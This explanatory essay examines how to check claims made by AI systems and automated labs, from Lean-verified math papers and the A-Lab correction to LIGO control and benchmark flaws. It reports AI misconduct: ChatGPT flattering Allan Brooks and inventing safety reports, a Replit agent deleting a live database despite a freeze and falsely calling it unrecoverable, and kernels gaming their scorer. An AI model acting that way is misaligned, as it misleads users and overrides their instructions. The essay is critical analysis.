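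Suppose the engineer tells the power controller to "charge the sensor by the door", and there are three sensors nearby. She has 99 earlier instructions for which she knows the right sensor, and for each one she looks up the probability the controller gave that sensor. She wants the right sensor to be on the shortlist at least 90% of the time, so she ranks the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, since 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If the 90th is 20%, the shortlist will include every sensor the controller rates at 20% or more. If it rates the three sensors at 55%, 30% and 15%, two are on the shortlist and the controller asks which one she means. If it rates them at 85%, 10% and 5%, only one is on the shortlist and the controller goes ahead.

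The method works because, if the new instruction resembles the old ones, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so that answer has a 90% chance of being in the top 90. This holds even if the controller's percentages are badly calibrated. A controller with poor discrimination would have longer shortlists and ask more often.

But the 90% is an average, so the right sensor might be on the shortlist 99% of the time for easy instructions and only half the time for hard ones. Choosing the right sensor also doesn't mean that the controller can power it. If the new instructions are unlike the old ones, the guarantee no longer holds, so conformal prediction can't make a forecast at 20 metres reliable either.

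Developers who build on commercial language models often can't see the probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore relies on the agent's written estimates. At every step, the agent states its confidence in its next action and, separately, how incomplete the user's request seems. If the request seems too incomplete, the software makes the agent ask a question. An agent told to "find me a shirt" might be unsure because many shirts look suitable or because the user gave no size, but it should ask the user only if the size is missing.

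Matsnev tested five models in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, and removed essential details from half the tasks. He scored the agents on whether they asked when they needed to and avoided needless questions. Using two separate estimates instead of a single confidence figure improved this score by an average of 73% on the household tasks, and gave the best score for every model in the shop. Unlike conformal prediction, the method offers no statistical guarantee, and an agent that is wrongly confident it has understood a request still won't ask.

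### Why failing a test doesn't prove inability

The rule for perfect records also applies when every attempt fails. If the controller fails all 30 attempts, its success rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 10%, and it might do much better under other conditions.

The scaffold alone can change a model's score substantially. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports tests by Epoch AI on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks Barkan and colleagues also used. Changing the scaffold altered GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The company that hosts a model can affect its score even more. On a set of difficult science questions, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others. Epoch AI found that some providers cut answers short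 or passed on the wrong settings.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) suggests a way to separate the model from its scaffold. It adds an ability score for the model to one for the scaffold and predicts whether the pair will complete a given programming task. In the simplest version of this kind of model, the chance of success is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + s − d))

Here m is the model's ability, s is the scaffold's contribution and d is the task's difficulty. If m is 1 and d is 1.5, the chance of success is 50% when s is 0.5 and 27% when s is −0.5. The method predicted the results of new pairings of models and scaffolds very well, so a tester may not need to run every pairing.

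A system may also underperform on purpose, so a poor result is weaker evidence of inability if the system could benefit from failing.

If the controller fails, the engineer should record the coils, the tuning time, the scaffold and the instructions along with the result. She could then give it more time or a better scaffold. If she tries ten scaffolds and one succeeds, she should test that one again, because the success may have been luck. At 20 metres she has less reason to keep trying than she would with a failed programming task, since the calculation also predicts failure.

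A successful test can mislead too. The Decoder describes a small coding model, IQuest-Coder, that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench by looking up the finished repairs, which someone had left in the test files.

### Claims that a computer can check

For some claims, a proof can replace repeated trials. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean could confirm that the power link's efficiency formula follows from its assumptions, but not that the coils have a quality factor of 1,000.

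In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each with a Lean proof. On October 6, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

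Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's news roundup *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the ones without Lean proofs.

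Even when Lean accepts a proof, the written argument it was based on may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but their proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write their argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. Someone told only that the proof had passed might think the original argument was sound.

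Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result, its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires information about four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean code requires five, so the code proves a weaker result. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

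A Lean proof also can't confirm a model's account of how it worked or show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI says that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from roughly 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 families settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let outsiders see where it tends to fail.

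Outsiders can check even less of a claim OpenAI announced on October 26. The company says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, "exists" in the strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI has given it to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

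## What happened when machine claims about the physical world were checked

A computer can check every step of a proof, but to find out whether a grey powder contains a compound nobody has made before, someone has to examine the powder. In 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, analysed its own products and classified most of its attempts as successful. Its builders published the result in *Nature* and later had to correct it.

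### Forty-one materials in seventeen days

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that their A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted. They chose the targets from compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray machine measured the results. If the target made up half of the sample or less, the software tried another recipe.

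The claim of 41 new materials had two parts. The laboratory's software classified a sample as containing its target, and the builders concluded that the target was new, mainly because it was missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known crystals.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected to both parts within days, as VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others to go through the compounds one by one. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

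They examined 43 compounds, the original 41 and two that the A-Lab had made with human help. In seven cases the target made up less than half of the sample. Of the other 36, they found problems with 35, often more than one:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The builders fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
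| Nothing shows the predicted arrangement of atoms, and chemists already knew a version without it | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already in the ICSD | 3 |

Five of the supposedly new compounds were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

### How the analysis could report success wrongly

When X-rays hit a powdered crystal, they scatter strongly at certain angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. A program can calculate the pattern for a proposed crystal and adjust details such as its dimensions until the calculated peaks match the measured ones. This method, called Rietveld refinement, shows how well a proposed crystal fits the data, but another crystal might fit just as well.

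The A-Lab first used a neural network to guess which compounds were in a sample. For each target, the builders trained it on simulated patterns of known compounds containing the same elements and on the predicted pattern of the target. To get a confidence figure, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half of its connections randomly switched off, and counted how many gave the same answer. This measures consistency, so the versions could all agree on a wrong answer. The models that Yax and colleagues trained did this on medical questions.

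A second program then refined the fit to minimize the difference between the calculated and measured patterns. If the result indicated that the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab stopped trying recipes for it, so a false success also ended the experiments that might have exposed it.

The most common problem involved disorder in how atoms are arranged. In a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the metal atoms sit at regular positions, but magnesium and nickel may either alternate in a fixed pattern or fill those positions at random. The database of predictions contained only fixed patterns, because the calculations can't represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. A known random mixture could therefore appear in the database as a new ordered compound.

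One target, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how chemists can tell the difference. The ordered compound would produce an extra peak at about 21.1°, but the measured pattern had none. The spacing of the atoms also matched a random mixture of two well-known oxides. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide, 4.1718 in nickel oxide and 4.2031 in the A-Lab's sample. In random mixtures, the width changes steadily with the proportion of nickel, so the nickel share should be:

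(4.214 − 4.2031) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 26%

The recipe called for 25%. The sample was almost certainly the ordinary mixture, which chemists have studied for years.

X-rays can't always show whether a compound is ordered or random. For a target containing lead, tin and antimony, the two versions have almost identical patterns, because X-rays scatter from electrons and a tin atom has 50 while an antimony atom has 51. Even a perfect fit is about equally likely with either version, so it can't show which one the furnace produced.

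Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material should first try to explain the data with known ones. They did this for the tin compound and found that a known compound related to a pigment, plus some tin oxide, fitted the data well. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which weakens their fits, and they don't claim the fits are definitive.

### The reply and the correction

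Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. He said he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" (Chemistry World, 2024), but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He also posted new data that, according to VentureBeat, supported the claim that the compounds had the right ingredients. The data don't resolve the objection about disorder, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions.

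Szymanski and colleagues, who built the A-Lab, later repeated the analysis by hand. In their *Author Correction*, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They dropped a 41st compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports a success rate of 36 out of 57, or 63%. The PubMed Central copy still includes the claim, in a one-sentence summary, that the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds".

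The correction and the critique conflict less than they seem to. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in either an ordered or a partly disordered form, so a random mixture that chemists already knew can count as a success. By that standard the A-Lab worked quite well. Leeman and colleagues asked whether it had found anything new, and the correction no longer claims that it had. The two groups still appear to disagree about some of the poor fits. Szymanski and colleagues say that in each of the 36 cases they could fit the data satisfactorily only by including the target. They made that judgement about their own work, although *Nature*'s reviewers assessed it.

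The A-Lab's results would have been clearer with each stage reported separately. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of laboratories run by learning systems, recommends separate counts of experiments attempted, valid experiments and confirmed claims. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, and about 30% produced their targets. Those successful recipes yielded 36 of the 57 target compounds, and none of the 36 is undisputedly new to science.

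Later work has had the same problems. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes attempts to make 34 predicted materials. It cites an earlier project that made 7 of 16 targets, six of which had reportedly been made before. It also warns that a compound missing from the ICSD may still appear in the literature, so the A-Lab's main test of novelty was too weak.

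Researchers still don't leave the final decision to software. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), a study of 240 syntheses, a specialist checked every automated X-ray analysis and considered alternative explanations. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) explains that the standard score for a fit can make a bad fit look good or a good fit look bad, so experts look at the pattern itself.

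Checking results takes time. The A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day. If a specialist needed two hours to check each one, a single day's results would take a full working week.

### Impossible performance in a simulation

Checking a design in a simulator is much faster, but the simulator may be wrong. This problem is well known to researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which make many variants of a design, score them, copy the best with small random changes, and repeat. If a software error gives some variants an impossibly high score, the algorithm will keep them and build on them.

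*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of unexpected results from evolutionary algorithms. In some, the algorithm exploited a bug that nobody knew about. In others, the software worked properly but the score didn't measure what the researchers wanted. Some algorithms also found better solutions than the researchers had expected, so a surprising score wasn't always a mistake. The collection can't show how often each outcome happens, because the organisers chose the best stories from 90 submissions.

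The power link could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the engineer simulates one of its coils in small time steps, using a simple technique called Euler's method. Within each step, the program assumes that the current and voltage keep changing at the rate they had at the start. For an oscillating circuit, this adds a little energy every time. Over one cycle, as a share of the energy in the coil, the false gain and the real loss are roughly:

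false gain ≈ 2π × ωΔt

real loss ≈ 2π / Q

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, Δt is the length of a step and Q is the coil's quality factor. At 200 kHz with steps of 10 nanoseconds, the simulated coil gains about 8% in energy per cycle, whereas a real coil with a Q of 1,000 loses 0.6%. The simulation therefore creates energy, which lets the coil power a receiver at 20 metres or at 200.

If the controller chose its settings by trial and error in this simulator, it would probably also raise the frequency, because the false gain grows with frequency. Its report of record performance would accurately describe the simulation. The engineer could catch the error by adding up the energy or by using much shorter time steps. At 200 kHz, the steps would have to be shorter than about 0.8 nanoseconds for the real loss to exceed the false gain.

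### The circuit that became a radio

Testing designs on real equipment removes errors of this kind, but a high score may still not mean what the researchers think. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal of its own. The algorithm could connect ten transistors in almost any way through a board of electronic switches, and it measured the output of each circuit it built. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the 25 kHz target.

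Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed they weren't oscillating stably. They were picking up radio signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

This happened because of how the circuits were scored. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell had decided to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the process started. The software took 20 readings over two thousandths of a second, and the radio signals were steady enough over that short time to earn a good score.

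The circuits received radio waves, although nobody had designed a radio. A simulation would have produced this result only if someone had thought to include the computers' radio signals. Despite their scores, the circuits were not oscillators, and they would presumably have stopped scoring well in a room without computers.

Even the real oscillators sometimes depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was connected, because it was acting as part of the circuit.

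A simulation can also lead people to reject a circuit that works. When the researchers simulated one of the oscillators that had worked on the bench, including all the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated circuit didn't oscillate.

The engineer's high meter reading at 20 metres could likewise be real power from somewhere else in the building. Switching the transmitter off would usually reveal this. Repeating the test in another building would show whether the link depends on something nobody has listed.

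### A thirtyfold improvement at LIGO

The most impressive claim to hold up in a test on real equipment concerns LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves from events such as colliding black holes. Even the strongest waves have the same effect as moving a mirror by about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, while earth tides and ground vibrations disturb the mirrors about ten trillion times as much. A control system has to hold the mirrors steady without adding vibrations of its own.

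Stronger control suppresses slow disturbances better but passes more noise from the sensors to the mirrors. Much of this noise falls between 10 and 30 Hz, where astronomers would like to observe heavier black holes. In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to manage this trade-off for the hardest of the loops that control the mirrors' angles.

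The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulation based on measurements of the observatory. Separate filters scored how well the mirrors stayed aligned and how much noise the controller added at different frequencies. The researchers multiplied these scores, which ranged from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.81, while 1 and 0.1 give only 0.1, so the network couldn't make up for poor alignment with very low noise. The researchers also varied the simulated ground vibrations and the behaviour of the mirrors during training, so that the network wouldn't depend on one version of the simulation.

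The network then controlled this loop at the LIGO observatory in Livingston, Louisiana, with no further training. During a test of more than ten minutes on 5 December 2024, it cut the loop's control noise between 10 and 30 Hz by a factor of more than 30, and up to 100 in parts of that range. The researchers measured the standard controller before and after the test, so a slow change in the observatory is unlikely to explain the difference. Earlier tests in April and August brought the total test time to well over an hour.

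The network's builders, mainly from Google DeepMind and LIGO, made the claim, not the network itself. They also ran the test and measured the noise from one loop. The effect on astronomy is still a calculation, which assumes that engineers can also remove the other technical noise.

Noise from independent sources adds as squares, so a large cut in one source may have only a modest effect on the total. Suppose the total noise at some frequency is 10 units, and this loop alone would produce 5. The other sources together then produce √(100 − 25), or about 8.7. Cutting the loop's noise by a factor of 30 would lower the total from 10 to about 8.7, or 13%. The reduction could be much larger at frequencies where the loop is the main source of noise.

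The improvement looks less mysterious given what the limit it beat assumes. Control theory sets strict limits on the trade-off only under certain conditions, mainly that the controller is linear, meaning that doubling its input doubles its output. A neural network doesn't have to be linear, and an engineer who asked which assumption had changed would have learned this.

Nonlinearity may not be the whole explanation, because Buchli and colleagues also designed improved linear controllers that did about as well as the neural network in simulation. The researchers judged these controllers unfit for the real observatory because they were unstable on their own and reacted too aggressively to disturbances. Someone looking only at the simulated noise figures could not have told which design would run safely on the detector.

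### Laws that no model could have read about

At LIGO, people had identified the problem and decided how to measure success. A more ambitious claim is that an AI system can work out for itself how an unfamiliar world behaves. This is hard to test in the real world because the answer may be in the model's training data.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invented five worlds, for physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology and cause and effect. Each has about five rules that differ from Earth's. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes how a system called Albert explored these worlds with three to six simulated instruments. Different agents in Albert proposed theories, chose experiments and carried them out. One agent could stop the search and submit a theory when it judged that it had found everything, and after 24 hours it had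 to submit its best theory so far.

The results varied widely between worlds. Albert found all five chemical rules with GPT-5.5 but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found all the rules of cause and effect with Gemini 3.5 Flash and missed one with GPT-5.5. In physics, genetics and ecology, it found at most three of the five rules with either model. Newer models did much better than those from six months earlier.

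These scores don't show how far to trust a theory that Albert submits, because Rowstron and Chadha didn't penalize false rules. A theory with three true rules and two invented ones scores the same as one with only the three true rules. Someone using the first theory would believe two false rules and wouldn't know which they were.

They also ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of finding each of five rules in each run. It will find 2.5 rules per run on average, but the best of three runs will average about 3.4. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), a short summary for the public, reports a significant spike in reasoning ability and mentions neither point.

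In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't consider this cheating, since old logs are useful evidence. But a theory copied from another run would have looked like an independent discovery, so they blocked access to the logs.

In a second test, closer to ordinary engineering, Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients using measurements with random errors. Each experiment after the first 15 reduced the score. The score also depended on the mixture's true quality, so an agent that trusted one lucky measurement would score lower than it expected. Letting the models write their own programs didn't reliably help. In that condition, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments, compared with GPT-5.4's 35.

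The invented worlds are a fair way to separate discovery from memory, but they are much tidier than a laboratory, where a powder can react incompletely or an instrument can pick up a signal from the computer next to it.

### Records that still need checking

Companies have recently made larger claims about real experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that an OpenAI agent worked with the robotic laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to make proteins without growing living cells. The team ran more than 36,000 different reactions and reported in a preprint that its production cost was 40% below a published benchmark.

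With so many reactions tested, the best result may be partly luck, so the cost figure is convincing only if it comes from new measurements of the recipe that produced that result. Another laboratory checking the figure would also have to use the same ingredient prices, or it might confirm the chemistry and still get a different cost.

Lila Sciences, a start-up, says its system helped produce and optimise an experimental cancer treatment at about 1% of the cost of the leading development effort. The treatment engineers a patient's own immune cells inside the body to attack tumours. Scientific American describes the claim as a company case study that nobody has independently confirmed. Development costs depend heavily on what a company includes, such as failed attempts or the price of the laboratory, so even an honest 1% figure could be misleading.

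### What separated the claims that held

The size of a claim was a poor guide to whether it was correct. A claimed thirtyfold cut in noise passed its test, but a claimed new ordered compound of magnesium and nickel probably never existed in the sample. The compound sounds like the more believable claim, since chemists make new compounds regularly.

The builders of both systems tested their own work, so who did the checking wasn't decisive either. The LIGO team measured the same quantity they made claims about and compared it with the old controller's performance on the same equipment. If the neural network had been no better, the measurements would have shown it. The A-Lab's X-ray analysis could show that a sample was consistent with its target, but often not that the target fit the data better than a known compound, and it could not show at all whether the target was new to science.

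The evolved radio failed for a similar reason. Its score came from real measurements, but the circuit could produce two thousandths of a second of steady output either by oscillating or by picking up a signal from a computer across the room. The researchers could tell the two apart with an oscilloscope, but they might not have used one if they had been satisfied with the score.

Outside checks matter most when the builders haven't thought of the correct alternative explanation. Palgrave and Schoop knew to look for disorder because solid-state chemists encounter it constantly. For the power link, the engineer could ask a radio specialist who didn't help build it to explain the reading at 20 metres without assuming the link works.

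## How overconfident machine claims have been handled

ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives outside Toronto, that a mathematical theory they had developed together could break the encryption that protects banks. It also said the theory could lead to inventions such as a levitation beam and a force-field vest. Brooks spent part of May 2025 looking for specialists to check the theory, but almost none replied. He had repeated doubts, but he believed ChatGPT for about three weeks.

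### Three weeks of reassurance

The conversation began with a question about pi. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, and the transcript runs to more than 3,000 pages. The New York Times later analysed it, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's account.

ChatGPT's claim that Brooks could build a levitation machine using "sound resonance" was a prediction about physics. ChatGPT also sent him shopping links for laboratory equipment. Sound waves can hold up droplets and small beads, which may have made a larger version seem less absurd.

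ChatGPT first wrote real programs to break encryption, but when they made little progress, it claimed to have succeeded anyway. It also said it could keep working while Brooks slept, which it couldn't do. Brooks had not finished high school and couldn't judge the code. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the material for the newspaper and was not persuaded by the formulas or the programs. He said that language models asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat".

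Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his discovery was real, and each time it reassured him. Those answers were worth little more than one, because they all came from the same unreliable source. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, explains that a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. After days of talk about a historic discovery, advice to get some sleep would not have fit.

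ChatGPT also urged Brooks to warn government agencies and security experts. When they didn't answer, it told him they were silent because his findings were so serious. If Brooks accepted that explanation, he could no longer treat their silence as evidence against the theory.

### A second opinion, asked for twice

According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), Brooks then consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, twice, with opposite results. The first time, he asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory were viable. Although the reply was only conditional, ChatGPT agreed with it enthusiastically, and it briefly comforted Brooks.

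On 24 May, Brooks started a new chat with Gemini, described the discovery neutrally as a hypothetical case, and asked for the odds that it was wrong. Gemini's reply put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For the next half hour, he copied each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT responded that the discovery was false.

A model from another company may not be a good check if it is given the same conversation. The New York Times gave parts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined. Gemini's useful answer therefore seems to have depended on starting a new conversation, and perhaps on the neutral question. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, and developers have since replaced these models.

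Gemini hadn't checked the mathematics either. It judged the claim mostly by how unlikely such discoveries are. A system that gave this answer to every amateur with a world-changing theory would nearly always be right, but it would reject the rare theory that was correct. Brooks had no measurements or working code, so Gemini's answer was still much better advice than he had been getting.

Someone who wants a second opinion of this kind should also check that the new chat doesn't draw on earlier ones. In early 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones, and Toner points out that a new chat with this feature on doesn't start fresh.

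### The report that OpenAI never received

Brooks then told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI, and it responded with a series of false claims. It said it was escalating the conversation for review, and later that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session". When Brooks asked for proof, according to Futurism, it said the conversation had automatically triggered a critical alert inside the system.

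Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, studied the transcript that autumn. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's insistence made even Adler wonder whether it had gained the ability to file reports since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it hadn't. Brooks could not have found this out by reading the conversation more carefully, because a real report and an invented one would have looked the same on his screen. Users could tell the two apart if the software displayed a receipt for each real report and the model couldn't write those receipts itself.

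Adler also ran OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that label a chatbot's messages, on one conversation of more than 200 messages. The classifiers flagged 86% of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91% for flattery about how special he was. Adler argues that OpenAI had the tools to notice the problem but had not connected them to any action. The percentages would be more informative alongside figures from ordinary chats, since a tutor whose student keeps getting the answer right will also agree most of the time. It is harder to excuse ChatGPT for agreeing with a theory of this kind for three weeks.

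OpenAI was slow to help as well. Brooks wrote to customer support and at first got generic replies, some about personalisation settings. Eventually a support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". In August 2025, OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks and better detection of distress, and it released GPT-5, which it had designed to flatter less. It later said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut inappropriate responses to distressed users by 65% to 80%. That figure is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't show whether ChatGPT makes fewer false claims about its abilities. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model Brooks had used, in February 2026.

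Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025. He wants damages, warning labels, a ban on false or misleading advice, and an independent monitor to audit the company. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) groups his suit with eleven others. OpenAI supported the grouping, while the plaintiffs in two of the other cases opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy approved it on 3 February 2026 and paused all twelve cases until a trial judge could take over. He found that the cases were complex and belonged together, but did not decide whether the accusations were true.

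The plaintiffs mainly argue that OpenAI designed a dangerous product and failed to warn people about it. If Brooks won on that basis, the verdict wouldn't necessarily make a company liable whenever its chatbot gives false information about itself.

### Speed-ups that came from a flaw in the scoring

Outsiders can find a false claim much faster when they have the code and know how to read it. In February 2025, Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models to write kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. Sakana reported that these kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used programming library.

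Programmers who tried the published kernels soon found that some of the reported speed-ups weren't real. One kernel, reported to be 150 times faster than the standard version, was actually about three times slower, so the claim was wrong by a factor of about 450. According to their reconstruction, the scoring program ran the standard kernel first, left the correct answer in memory, and then gave the new kernel the same block of memory for its output. The new kernel could skip most of the calculation, leave the old answer where it was, and pass the test.

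A rough calculation of the chip's limits can expose a result like this. Suppose a kernel has to read 8 gigabytes from a chip's memory, which can supply 2,000 gigabytes per second. Just reading the data takes at least 4 milliseconds. If the scoring program records 1 millisecond, either the kernel has not read all the data or the clock is wrong.

Sakana acknowledged within days that its system had found ways to cheat, apologised, tightened the scoring and revised the paper. Its researchers later published robust-kbench, a benchmark designed to be harder to exploit. The company had made the original claim itself, relying on an automatic score as the A-Lab's builders did. The stricter scoring could stop the same trick from producing another false result.

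### A database that could be restored after all

An AI system can also do harm by wrongly saying that something is impossible. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people write programs by describing them. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him he couldn't undo the deletion. Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked.

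If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand. People usually discover a false "I can" when they try the task, but they seldom test an "I can't", so that error is easy to overlook. Testing the claim took almost no effort compared with the possible loss, so it was worth trying even if the agent was probably right.

The agent also said it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated this. The record of its commands can't confirm this explanation of its inner workings.

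Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one, so that an agent's mistake during development wouldn't reach real data. The company was also working on a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan but not change the code. These changes limit the damage when an agent's statements are wrong, though they don't make the statements more accurate.

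Another change addressed the false statement more directly. Masad said the agent would have to search Replit's documentation, which describes the restore function. An agent that looks up what the product can do has a better basis for its answer than one that relies on its training. It could still misread the page or claim to have searched when it hadn't, so the software should also show the user the passage the agent found.

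### What developers now publish

Replit's customers learned about the agent's false claim because Lemkin posted about his experience online. Developers have since begun to report similar failures in their system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

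A test score and a count of behaviour seen in use measure different things. Developers choose a test's tasks, so the score depends on how often those tasks lead a model to stop early. A count from coding traffic reflects what users ask for, but it includes only the false reports the developer detects.

Even within one test, the choice of denominator can change how models compare. The table shows how much, using OverclaimBench's file-review results for two of the models tested, with 100 reviews each.

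| Model | Incomplete reviews | Misleading reports | Share of incomplete reviews | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 40 | 75% | 40% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 62 | 76% | 62% |

The two models are equally unreliable when they report on unfinished work. But a customer who orders a review is much less likely to get a misleading report from Fable 5, because it finishes more often. A buyer needs to see both figures on the card.

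A customer can read a system card before using the model, which is better than learning about a problem from a lawsuit. But publishing a rate doesn't change the model, and few people will read a long technical document before using a coding agent. The rate is most useful to someone who can act on it, such as a company that decides to check every report of finished work against the logs.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to an article from Santa Clara University. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The estimate gives a sense of the possible scale of cases like Brooks's, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT caused or worsened such a state, or how often it made false claims.

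### Who answers for what a chatbot says

The best-known ruling on who is responsible when someone relies on a machine's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. When Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother's death, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said customers couldn't get the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

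Air Canada argued, as the tribunal put it, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the site over another. It awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

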